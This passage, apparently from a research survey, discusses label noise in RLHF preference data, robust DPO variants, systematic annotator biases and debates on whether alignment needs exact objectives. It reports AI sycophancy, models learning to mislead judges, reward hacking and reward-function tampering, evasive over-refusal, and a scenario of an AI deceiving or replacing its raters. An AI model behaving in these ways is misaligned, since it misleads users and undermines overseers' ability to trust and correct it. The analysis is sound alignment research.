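cDPO did worse than ordinary DPO in all six comparisons. The extra shrinkage probably explains this, especially at a flip rate of 40%. A unanimous preference then appears in only 60% of the labels, and cDPO reduces it to 52%.

Label smoothing worked better with PPO than with DPO. On the same film reviews, the average score was 0.78 with ordinary PPO, 0.87 with a smoothed reward model and 0.94 with the rDPO correction applied to the reward model. A smoothed reward model leaves small gaps between scores but can still rank reviews correctly, and a policy trained with a weak KL penalty depends mostly on the ranking. Chowdhury and colleagues also cite *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), which found that the same smoothing improved reward models trained on noisy data. Label smoothing therefore looks more promising for reward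 models than for DPO, although the PPO result comes from a single easy task.

rDPO beat ordinary DPO in five of the six comparisons. Its most impressive result is on the film reviews, where it scored 0.99 at every checkpoint from 200 to 1,000 steps. Conditions there suited it unusually well, because the flips were completely random and the researchers had chosen the flip rate themselves. On Anthropic's dataset with 40% flips, rDPO raised preference accuracy by only about two points, from 55.2% to 57.1%.

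Without added label flips, the evidence for rDPO is mixed, since it improved three models but made Pythia-2.8B worse. Chowdhury and colleagues chose rDPO's ε by comparing accuracy on part of the test set and gave cDPO the same value, which may have slightly favoured rDPO.

Dr. DPO had the highest win rate in every test that included it. It also had the highest preference accuracy at every flip rate, from 66.2% without added flips (2.6 points above DPO) to 58.8% with 40% flips (3.6 points above DPO). The win rates are less convincing because they swing without explanation. For example, Dr. DPO's win rate rose five points at 40% flips, so its eight-point lead over rDPO there is hard to trust.

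Wu and colleagues found an improvement even without added label flips, which they take as a sign that the dataset already contains wrong labels. That is plausible, but giving less weight to labels that fit badly could also help by preventing the policy from memorising difficult ones. Independent tests on other datasets with natural errors would help settle how much of the gain comes from reducing the effect of wrong labels.

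### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

Real annotators make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, and a single ε cannot capture this. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, propose Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), which estimates a flip probability for every pair while training the policy. They assume that an annotator first forms a preference according to the Bradley-Terry model and that something external, such as a distraction, then reverses the label with a probability that depends on the pair. If εₓ is that probability, the loss is

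−log[(1 − εₓ)p + εₓ(1 − p)]

The expression in brackets is the random-flip formula for a noisy preference, with a separate flip rate for each pair. If the flip rates are right, this loss recovers the clean preference when labels are unlimited, as rDPO does. Unlike the rDPO loss, it has a fixed lower bound, so the model cannot keep reducing it indefinitely by memorising a label.

A small logistic model estimates the flip probability εₓ from six features: the average and the difference of the two answers' lengths, log-probabilities under the policy, and implied rewards. The policy trains alone at first, because networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels. The flip model is then trained using the policy, and training then alternates between the two.

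FA-DPO and Dr. DPO give little weight to labels that the policy strongly contradicts, whereas DPO and rDPO give those labels the most weight. The figures below use an estimated flip rate of 20% for FA-DPO and a β′ of 1 for Dr. DPO, whose weights are shown before they are divided by their average.

| Probability the policy gives the recorded label | DPO | Dr. DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
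| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

If FA-DPO estimates a label's flip rate at 50%, the label has no effect. Above 50%, its weight becomes negative and the policy learns to prefer the response the annotator rejected. This can fix wrong labels automatically, but it can also reverse correct ones if the estimate is wrong.

The estimate is hard to get right because the labels alone do not determine it. If 80% of the labels on similar pairs favor B, it may be that 80% of people prefer B and every label is correct, or that everyone prefers B and a fifth of the labels are wrong. FA-DPO distinguishes these explanations only through the assumed form of the flip model. Four of the flip model's six features (all except the two based on length) come from the policy being trained and change as it learns. If the policy has learned a mistake, the flip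 model could therefore treat labels that contradict the mistake as flips.

The features also don't record which answer the annotator preferred. The length feature, for instance, measures how much the two answers differ in length but not whether the preferred one is longer. FA-DPO can therefore learn that annotators make more mistakes when the answers differ greatly in length, but not that they wrongly favour the longer answer.

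The guarantee that FA-DPO learns the same policy as it would from clean labels depends on accurate flip rates. Testing on artificial flips that follow the chosen features would make the method look better than it is. A fairer test would be to have people carefully relabel a few hundred pairs from a natural dataset and check whether the pairs with high estimated flip rates contain more mistakes. Developers could use the same check to decide whether to trust the method on their own data.

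### Matching the remedy to the noise

Whichever remedy they choose, developers should also train an ordinary model on the unaltered labels and have people compare the two models' answers. Without that baseline, most of the warning signs below are easy to miss.

| What the developer knows about the noise | What to do | Sign that it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors look random, and new pairs are cheap | Keep all the labels and buy single labels on new pairs | Extra labels no longer improve the answers |
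| Errors look random, but new pairs are scarce or cost over twice as much as judging them | Buy three labels per pair and keep the individual votes | Majority choices match a fresh judge no more often than single labels do |
| Errors fall mainly on close pairs, and the dataset is large | Drop the closest pairs, using a scorer trained on other data | The win rate falls, or the remaining pairs differ mostly in length or format |
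| Some annotators or sources are wrong more than a third of the time | Give their labels less weight, or drop them | Accuracy falls on a carefully labelled test set |
| An AI supplied the labels, and there is money for a few human ones | Send the labels that a reward model contradicts most strongly to people | People side with the AI's label in most of these cases |
| Flips are random, and their rate is known | Use rDPO, starting with a low ε | The loss turns strongly negative, or reward gaps keep growing |
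| Flips are random, but their rate is unknown | Try Dr. DPO with a β′ of 1 | Correct labels on unusual questions receive very little weight |
| Error rates vary with the content of the pair | Try FA-DPO, and relabel a sample | Pairs with high estimated flip rates contain no more errors than the rest |
| Poor answers in the fine-tuning data, with sound preference labels | Lower β or replace the answers | The learned reward rises while people judge the answers to be worse |

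## Checking for labelling errors that share a direction

Remedies for random flips do not correct an error that most annotators make in the same direction. If annotators consistently overrate long answers, extra labels repeat the mistake, majority voting strengthens it, and the policy learns to write long answers. Developers can detect such errors only with evidence from outside the original labels.

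### A reward model with two features

Suppose a correct answer is worth 2 points and a wrong one 0, whatever their length, but annotators choose as if every 100 words added 1 point. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 88% of them pick a correct answer over a wrong one of the same length, and 73% pick the longer of two correct answers that differ by 100 words. Most annotators prefer a wrong answer once it is more than 200 words longer than a correct one.

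A reward model with one weight for correctness and one for length learns the annotators' preferences, including the bonus for length. Random label flips then shrink both weights. The table assumes unlimited labels on two kinds of pair, one that differs only in correctness and one that differs only in length, by 100 words.

| Flip rate | Weight on correctness | Weight per 100 words | Extra words that outweigh a correct answer |
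|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 200 |
| 20% | 0.99 | 0.57 | 173 |
| 40% | 0.31 | 0.19 | 166 |

Random flips shrink large gaps more than small ones, so here they make the length bonus slightly stronger relative to correctness. Correcting the loss for the flip rate, as rDPO does, would only restore the first row, which still contains the bonus. Majority voting makes the length bonus larger, because if 73% of annotators prefer the longer answer, a majority of three picks it 82% of the time.

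Collecting more labels doesn't correct the error either. The length weight should be zero, but at a flip rate of 20%, 100 labels on the pairs that differ in length give an estimate of 0.57, plus or minus 0.21. With 10,000 labels, the margin narrows to 0.02, but the estimate stays near 0.57.

### How harder training buys more length

If the policy can write answers that are both correct and long, the length bonus only makes readers spend more time. It does more damage when the policy can write correct answers or long ones, but not answers that are both. Suppose it can give three answers to a question: a correct one of 100 words, a wrong one of 100 words and a wrong one of 400 words. The reference policy writes them 45%, 54% and 1% of the time, and the reward model, trained without random flips, scores them 3, 1 and 4.

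The last column shows a second group of annotators, who have no length bonus but flip 20% of their labels at random.

| β | Average learned reward | Average length in words | Correct, with the length bonus | Correct, with random flips instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1.93 | 103 | 45% | 45% |
| 1 | 2.78 | 115 | 82% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 3.10 | 142 | 84% | 85% |
| 0.25 | 3.55 | 264 | 45% | 98% |
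| 0.1 | 4.00 | 399 | 0.2% | over 99.9% |

Under a strong KL penalty, the policy trained on biased labels does better than the one trained on random flips. The biased-label policy mostly learns to avoid the short wrong answer, because the long one is too rare to matter. As the penalty weakens, the policy comes to favor the long wrong answer. Lowering β therefore makes a useful policy useless here, although it partly compensates for random flips. The learned reward can't be used to detect this failure, because it keeps rising as β falls in the table.

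*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same process for answers that endorse the user's view, where biased comparisons lead to a biased reward, which then amplifies the behaviour. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), whether a behaviour becomes more or less common depends on its covariance with the learned reward under the starting policy. For a property that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance is positive if answers with the property score higher on average than answers without it.

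In the example, correct answers score 3 and the reference policy's wrong answers average 1.05, so training at first makes correct answers more common. By the time β reaches 0.25, nearly all the remaining wrong answers are long ones that score 4, and further training makes correct answers rarer. Checking only the starting policy would have revealed the early improvement but not the later collapse.

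### Copied summaries, evasive answers and a reversed sign

Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using labels from an outside firm. The models learned to copy, taking 71% of their sentences straight from the source for the Reddit posts and 98% for the news articles. The annotators preferred these summaries to the human-written reference summaries for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. They chose a crude baseline, which copied the first three sentences of the source, over the trained models for 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles.

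The copying models wrote more accurate summaries. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, and the copying models made only supported statements in 26 on one dataset and 29 on the other. A model that had first learned from human summaries copied far less, but was accurate in only 11 and 20 respectively. Annotators were told to penalise inaccuracy and were told nothing about copying, so those who rewarded copied sentences were partly following their instructions.

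Annotators also preferred copied text to the human summaries, which accuracy doesn't explain. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some annotators checked mainly for copying because that is quick, and admit they failed to detect and penalise this. The same annotators had a kappa of only 0.28 when they chose among four summaries from the untrained model. Annotators who disagree about most pairs can still share a shortcut, and the model will learn it in training.

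In the harmlessness data for Anthropic's assistant, the shared preference was for evasive answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, report that the earlier assistant often refused controversial questions and could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. They trace this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive responses to harmful requests. The workers may not have been careless, since they had to pick the more harmful of two replies and "I don't know" is rarely the more harmful one.

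For the later paper, the researchers told evaluators to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. They say this instruction is why the gap in harmlessness scores was not larger between the model trained only for helpfulness and the one also trained for harmlessness. The instruction changed the result without any change in the annotators' attention or skill, so the problem was at least partly in the task.

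Ziegler and colleagues describe a bug that shows the effect of a perfectly consistent error. They were training a model to continue stories in a happy tone when a code change reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model was optimized for negative sentiment while staying close to natural language. Because the instructions told annotators to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggest giving every annotator a way to stop a run.

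The labels were correct, but the effect resembles a 100% flip rate. Flipping every label reverses every preference but preserves the amount of information in the labels and the rate at which annotators agree with each other.

### Labels that favour agreement with the user

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is the best-studied systematic error in preference labels. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first showed how common it was in five assistants. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

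To find out whether the labels encouraged models to agree with users, the researchers had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then used logistic regression to predict the human choices from these features. The regression was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. More truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

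No single feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, but an effect of that size can still matter. A 56% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. With β at 0.1, a policy that learned this gap would favour the preferred answer by 11 to 1 if nothing else separated the two. Most real pairs differ in many ways, however, and truthfulness often favours the other answer.

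Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to compare replies that corrected the user with persuasive replies that agreed. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no stake in the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so this result reflects what they could verify more than a taste for flattery.

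Best-of-N selection shows how much sycophancy results from the reward model's errors. The researchers told a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 replies to each misconception and kept the highest-scoring one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the replies that Claude 2's reward model selected were still sycophantic. A selector that always preferred truthful replies would have reduced this to about 25%.

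Training had a mixed effect on sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user and to repeat the user's mistakes. In a separate experiment, best-of-N selection with the same reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so preference labels can't be its only cause.

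Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked for the origin of sycophancy more directly, in 13 public checkpoints from five model families. They found two behaviours with different origins. One, dropping a correct answer when the user objects, was largely absent from the base models but present in every post-trained checkpoint. When the objection named an alternative, most of the post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The contrast with the base models points to post-training as the source, but post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning, so the contrast alone doesn't show that the preference labels caused the behaviour.

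### Judges who cannot see the evidence

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) claimed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to spot. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

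| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, it rose, and the models misled people far less often.

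Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that neither reward model for the question task ever received the passage. The policy received only the first few hundred tokens of passages that averaged about 5,000, which they estimate made 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. A policy in that position can learn to sound right without learning to answer correctly. In their reproduction, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

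They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, the full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, though it no longer got worse as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings, and they do not dispute that models can learn to mislead people.

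The original figures are therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, but better evidence about judges who lack the facts. Such judges all favour whatever sounds plausible, so hiring more of them would not help. In the one setting that Chandna and colleagues reran, much of the improvement came from letting the model and the judge read the passage.

### Separating two causes of over-optimisation

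Systematic labelling errors are only one cause of over-optimisation. A reward model also makes errors because it is trained on a finite set of labels, and a policy trained against it learns to produce the answers whose scores those errors inflate most.

In their 2022 work on Anthropic's assistant, Bai, Jones and colleagues split the human comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They trained the policy against the first model and used the second only to score the results. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the first model's scores became higher. The same annotators had labelled both halves, so a bias they all shared would have raised both scores equally. The gap between the scores therefore measures only what the first model learned from its own half of the data.

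Gao, Schulman and Hilton removed labelling errors altogether, since their gold scorer both labelled the pairs and judged the results. Over-optimisation still occurred. For best-of-N selection, the gain in gold score followed the curve

d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are fitted constants. The gain peaks at d = a/2b and is back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Larger reward models and more labels improved the results. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* found the same benefit from extra labels in 2026, even with a third of the labels differing from the clean ones. Those errors had no shared direction, so they could average out. More data would not have removed a length bonus.

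Developers can estimate the two causes separately by having four judges compare the trained policy's answers with the starting policy's. The win rates below are invented, on the assumption that both groups of people make random errors on 16% of pairs.

| Judge | Prefers the new answer | What a drop from the row above suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model used in training | 90% | – |
| Reward model trained on other labels from the same annotators | 80% | The first model fitted accidents of its own data |
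| The same annotators, labelling the new answers | 70% | Random slips, or reward models that fail on unfamiliar text |
| Experts with enough time and reference material | 58% | Errors that the annotators share |

Random slips alone would turn an 80% win rate into 70% (0.16 + 0.68 × 0.8), so the third row is not evidence that the reward models fail on the new text. The experts slip equally often, so slips can't explain the last drop. After correcting for slips, the experts' judgments imply a real win rate of about 62%, while the annotators' preferences imply 80%. Collecting more of the same labels might close the first gap, but it would not close the gap between 62% and 80%.

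### Equal error rates, unequal damage

Labelling errors that share a direction can do more harm than random errors at the same rate, so Gao, Alon and Metzler's conclusion that the rate of noise matters more than its type does not extend to them. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 pairs are mislabelled. If the errors are random, about 80% of the labels favour the better answer in every kind of pair, and a model that pools the labels can get every pair right. If the errors are instead exactly the 2,000 pairs in which the worse answer is much longer, a model that learns the labels perfectly gets all 2,000 wrong.

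Agreement rate would wrongly rank the dataset with shared errors above the one with independent errors. Two annotators who err independently on 20% of pairs agree on 68% of them, while two who share a habit of favouring longer responses and make no other mistakes agree on all of them.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, studied shared errors of this kind. They trained strong language models, called students, on labels from weaker models, whose mistakes depend on the content. They then measured how much of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels each student closed. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model closed about half of the gap. On reward modelling, students usually closed only about 10%, and almost never more than 20%. If the weak model were right on 60% of pairs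 and the strong model trained on correct labels on 80%, closing 10% of the gap would bring the student to 62%.

A strong model trained on weak labels can avoid reproducing errors that it can't predict. In a synthetic test, Burns and colleagues held the accuracy of the weak labels fixed and changed only the kind of error. The strong models were much more accurate than the labels when the errors were random, but they reproduced the errors when they could predict them. The small gains in reward modelling are therefore a reason to doubt that a capable model will correct for its annotators' habits, although the weak labels came from models, not people.

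Some content-dependent errors are less harmful. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) compared eight kinds of content-dependent noise with uniform flips at the same rates. Simulated robots learned to walk or run from comparisons of short movements, using RIME, a training algorithm that filters or reverses suspicious labels. The table shows some of the results, given as the average return over five runs at a 30% error rate (higher is better).

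| Where the errors fall | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere (uniform flips) | 363 ± 177 | 473 ± 83 | 313 ± 194 |
| Pairs the reward model scores almost equally | 498 ± 130 | 182 ± 114 | 195 ± 118 |
| Pairs that look alike to a trained encoder | 663 ± 173 | 369 ± 163 | 230 ± 152 |
| Uncertain pairs with contrasting joint forces | 338 ± 201 | 403 ± 50 | 130 ± 67 |

Across all four error rates, content-dependent noise gave a lower average return than uniform flips in 30 of 32 comparisons on HalfCheetah, 24 of 32 on Quadruped, and 11 of 32 on Walker. Many of these differences are smaller than the spread between runs, but the error rate alone still predicts the outcome poorly. On HalfCheetah with a 40% error rate, the return was 309 with uniform flips and 2 with errors on close pairs.

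Li and colleagues also used AI models that look at images as annotators. On CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole, the smallest model mislabelled 46% of pairs. The agent trained on its labels still scored −201, while an agent trained on labels flipped uniformly at random at the same rate scored −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes were on images that looked nearly the same, where a wrong label matters little. On a harder football task, the model was wrong just as often, and both agents failed.

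These experiments are only a partial test of directional error. Li and colleagues assume that swapping the two movements leaves the chance of a flip unchanged, so most of their noise doesn't favour one kind of movement the way a length bonus favours longer answers. Their errors on close pairs are also harsher than real ones, because Li and colleagues reverse every label in the targeted group, as Wu did with reward models. The results are more useful as a warning about remedies. RIME, which was built for uniform flips, often did worse than methods with no filter. In 94% of the cases on HalfCheetah, it was not the best of the four methods tested.

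### Checks that reveal a shared direction

The regression that Sharma and colleagues used is the cheapest check because it needs no new labels. A developer lists features that might sway annotators, has a language model mark which answer in each pair shows more of each feature, and predicts the labels from those marks. The result shows which features annotators favour, but some of those preferences may be justified, since longer answers may be more complete. The features can also overlap. Sharma and colleagues had to combine users' stated and implied beliefs because they could not reliably separate the two effects in their data.

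To find out how much of a preference is justified, a developer needs expert labels on the same pairs. Suppose annotators and experts both label 400 pairs of equally correct answers that differ by 100 words. In the two-feature example with 20% random flips, annotators pick the longer answer 64% of the time and unbiased experts 50%. The standard error of that difference is about 3.5 points, so 400 pairs are enough to detect the length bonus, but detecting a smaller bias would take far more.

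Expert relabelling also allows a direct test of direction, as follows.

1. Have two experts label 400 random pairs without seeing the original labels, and keep the pairs on which they agree.
2. Count the original labels that contradict them. Suppose there are 60.
3. Work out how often the longer answer is the worse one, according to the experts. Suppose it is 45%. Random errors would then favour the longer answer in about 27 of the 60 cases, give or take four.
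4. Compare this with the actual number. If 45 of the 60 wrong labels favour the longer answer, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

The correct baseline in the third step is 45%, rather than 50%. If the longer answer were worse in 75% of pairs, random errors would favour it in about 45 out of 60 cases.

The experts must not share the annotators' weakness. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes per passage, and Sharma and colleagues deliberately withheld reference sources from their crowdworkers to see how well non-experts judge. An audit should give experts enough time and access to reference sources. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passage still contained enough information to settle each question. As a preliminary check, developers can ask the same about whatever their annotators and reward models see.

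Held-out judges are most informative when developers use them at several points in training. In the two-feature example, a careful judge would see the model improve at first and collapse later, but a single early test would miss the collapse. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who trained it, because their approval shows only that the model has learned to please them. Judges from another supplier are better, though they may have the same habits as the original labellers. On tasks such as programming, a large set of hidden tests can replace human judgement for part of the evaluation.

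Developers can also change one feature of an answer and see whether the reward model's score changes. They can pad a correct answer with repetition, replace an explanation with a polite refusal, or add a sentence that agrees with the user. Sharma and colleagues tested assistants in a similar way, adding "I wrote this" or "I really dislike this" to requests for feedback on the same text. If the reward model's score changes when the answer's quality has not, that is direct evidence of bias in the model. Annotators can then label pairs of answers that differ only in that feature, which can show whether they share the bias.

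Each of these checks tests for a bias that someone has already thought of. To find others, developers can sample many answers and read the ones the reward model scores highest alongside ordinary ones. Copying is easy to spot this way, and Ziegler and colleagues confirmed the copying by counting how many summary sentences appeared word for word in the source.

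## Judging what noise tolerance says about the need for exact objectives

Language models improve even when a fifth of their preference labels are wrong. That fact invites a larger conclusion about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend:

1. Many preference labels are wrong.
2. Models trained on them behave broadly well.
3. Therefore, alignment does not need an exact objective.

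The first premise is well supported, since the flip rate is probably 17% to 20% for OpenAI's summaries and higher for Anthropic's conversations. The second needs checking. Only the weaker versions of the conclusion follow. Developers clearly don't need flawless labels, but experiments with random flips provide little evidence on whether they can safely train a system towards a target whose best outcome differs from what they want.

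### Whether values are easy to learn

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope come close to this argument in *AI is easy to control* (2023). They put the risk that AI causes human extinction at about 1%, as Steven Byrnes notes in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. They reason that almost everyone in a society shares its values, so values "must remain simple enough to be learned by children within a few years". If values are that simple, even careless labels might be enough to identify them. In *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), Pope adds that models encounter human values directly during training.

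Critics accept much of this. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* grants that a capable AI can learn human values, and guesses that a description of them would take up less than a gigabyte. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* also treats an AI's ability to work out what people want as undisputed. Critics object that a system can know what people want without acting on it, just as a con artist can understand his victims' wishes without serving them.

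A pretrained model that already has the concept of a helpful answer needs fewer labels to learn to give one, which may partly explain why label noise does so little harm. But the model also has the concepts of flattering answers and long ones, and if the labels favour those, it will learn to give them just as readily.

### Whether models pursue reward

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, reaches a similar position from a different argument. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he imagines someone training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the bin, and those computations are mostly about rubbish. Turner therefore expects the robot to put rubbish away, and sees no reason to expect it to seek button presses. He advises researchers to stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximise, arguing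 that training won't produce a system that maximises them.

Turner limited the claim to methods such as PPO and said he had not analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. Others think he understated the danger. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

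On his website, TurnTrout, Turner later distinguished two behaviours that people call reward hacking. In reward optimisation, a system seeks the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that calculates it. In specification gaming, it finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test results into a program instead of solving the problem. Turner thinks nearly all observed cases are specification gaming. When Anthropic tried to lead Claude step by step towards changing its own reward function, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, by his count. But he considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have already learned what reward is when reinforcement learning begins.

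This dispute matters less for preference labels than it may seem. Training can strengthen a model's habit of writing needlessly long answers even if the model does not pursue reward. Turner's account explains why a few random errors do little lasting harm, since correct labels outnumber them and strengthen better habits. It does not show that errors are harmless when they nearly always strengthen the same bad habit.

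### Why Yudkowsky expects predictable errors to be fatal

Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses this kind of error in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He writes that "Human raters make systematic errors" and calls these errors regular and predictable. The model that best predicts human ratings must also predict the raters' mistakes, so it gives high scores to whatever raters mistakenly rate highly. Yudkowsky concludes that a system that perfectly learned and maximised those ratings would kill the raters. It could obtain the highest ratings by deceiving or replacing them.

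*Nicholas Decker in Hell*, a satire on the blog Astral Codex Ten, mocks the assumption that AI systems will make only "random uncorrelated errors" that RLHF can train away.

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue about Yudkowsky's claim, begins with the question of why a small bias should be fatal. A reward model that is wrong in some places would presumably lose value only in those places. The reply is that an approximate reward is fine if it is roughly right everywhere, but that human ratings are wildly wrong in some situations. One speaker recalls deciding at 20 to maximise the number of pages read per day, and then drifting towards lighter books. Page count may have been a reasonable measure of the speaker's earlier reading, but it became a poor one once the speaker tried to maximise it.

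Defenders of current training can reasonably reply that Yudkowsky's claim applies only to a system that maximises ratings, and that a model trained on ratings may not become one. The dialogue acknowledges this gap but gives a reason to expect such a system. Whenever the ratings and the intended goal conflict during training, a model that follows the ratings earns more reward, so training favours it.

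The objector answers that raters would punish any attempt to seize control of them, and that the model may adopt a simple rule such as "don't hurt people" before it understands how the ratings work. For this to work, the model must generalise far enough to get from "stabbing people is bad" to "violating anyone's bodily autonomy is bad", but not so far that it reaches "whatever lowers my rating is bad". Nobody has shown how far training would lead a highly capable model to generalise, and the good behaviour of present chatbots is compatible with several answers.

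Yudkowsky also denies that an exact objective would be enough. He argues that evolution selected humans very strictly for reproductive success, yet people use contraception. Turner uses the same example to show that selecting for reward need not produce reward seekers, although in another post on TurnTrout he disputes that evolution is the only known case of its kind. Both doubt that training on an exact objective produces a system that pursues it. Turner concludes that researchers should study what training reinforces, while Yudkowsky counts this mismatch as another way alignment can fail. Neither argument depends on how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate.

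### Noisy measurement and wrong targets

When fewer than half of preference labels are flipped at random, the best answer usually still gets the highest score, so the labels are a noisy measurement of the right target. Collecting more labels averages out random errors but not systematic ones, just as repeated weighing corrects for a kitchen scale that jitters by 5 grams but not for one that reads too heavy whenever the box is tall.

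The success of training with noisy labels refutes some strong claims about what alignment requires. Developers don't have to make every label correct or write down human values in full before training can help. Stiennon and colleagues never had a complete definition of a good summary, but their models learned to write better summaries.

A wrong target differs from label noise because a small error in the target can change which behaviour scores highest. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with three states. The true reward is 0 in the common state, −1 in an instrumental state that is useful only as a means, and a large value M at the final goal. A mistaken reward function gives the instrumental state M/20 instead. After reaching the goal, the agent spends a very long time in the common state, so its average reward is low. If M is 1,000 and the agent reaches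 the goal once every 100 steps, it averages about 10 per step. If it stays in the instrumental state, it averages 50 under the mistaken reward and −1 under the true one.

The reward for the instrumental state was only a twentieth of the reward for the goal, yet the highest-scoring policy never reaches the goal. The example is artificial, and it assumes an agent that finds this policy and follows it indefinitely. It still shows why the size of an error is a poor guide to its consequences. An inexact reward is safe when the behaviours it scores highest, among those the system can find, are also good. This requirement is weaker than exactness but much stronger than a flip rate below 50%.

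### What happens to values that an objective omits

Labels can also miss something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed a robot whose objective includes only some of the attributes its user values. The user is better off with more of any attribute, but limited resources prevent the robot from increasing them all. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

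In the example, the designers of a recommendation system value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement, because diversity and well-being are harder to measure. The table shows one possible path, using invented starting values, in which no value can fall below zero.

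| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Objective given to the system | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early gains | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Best point for the designers | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further optimisation | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Complete optimisation | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the incomplete objective helps at first, because revenue and engagement are scarce and giving up a little diversity increases them a lot. Later the lost diversity outweighs the gains, but the system's own score keeps rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles at a single state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it further to raise its score.

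The loss in the table is modest because no attribute can fall below zero. The paper's main theorem shows that for any level of utility, however bad, complete optimisation takes the user to that level or below it if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every choice of omitted attributes and every optimisation method, provided that the user's preferences and resources meet one condition.

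The condition is that, for any chosen level of utility, the achievable states at least that good form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than that level. The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns, as each additional unit of an attribute becomes worth less relative to the resources it takes. By the theorem's converse, where the condition fails, some incomplete objective and some path avoid the guaranteed loss.

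Several assumptions limit what the theorem implies about language models. It assumes that the objective never changes and that the robot pushes its score as close as possible to the maximum. It also assumes that the objective ignores the omitted attributes completely, whereas annotators see a whole answer and can react to anything they notice. The attributes most at risk are therefore those that annotators cannot see, such as whether a cited source exists. Finally, an omitted attribute suffers only if it competes with a rewarded one. Politeness need not reduce accuracy, but checking a source takes effort that a model could spend on sounding convincing.

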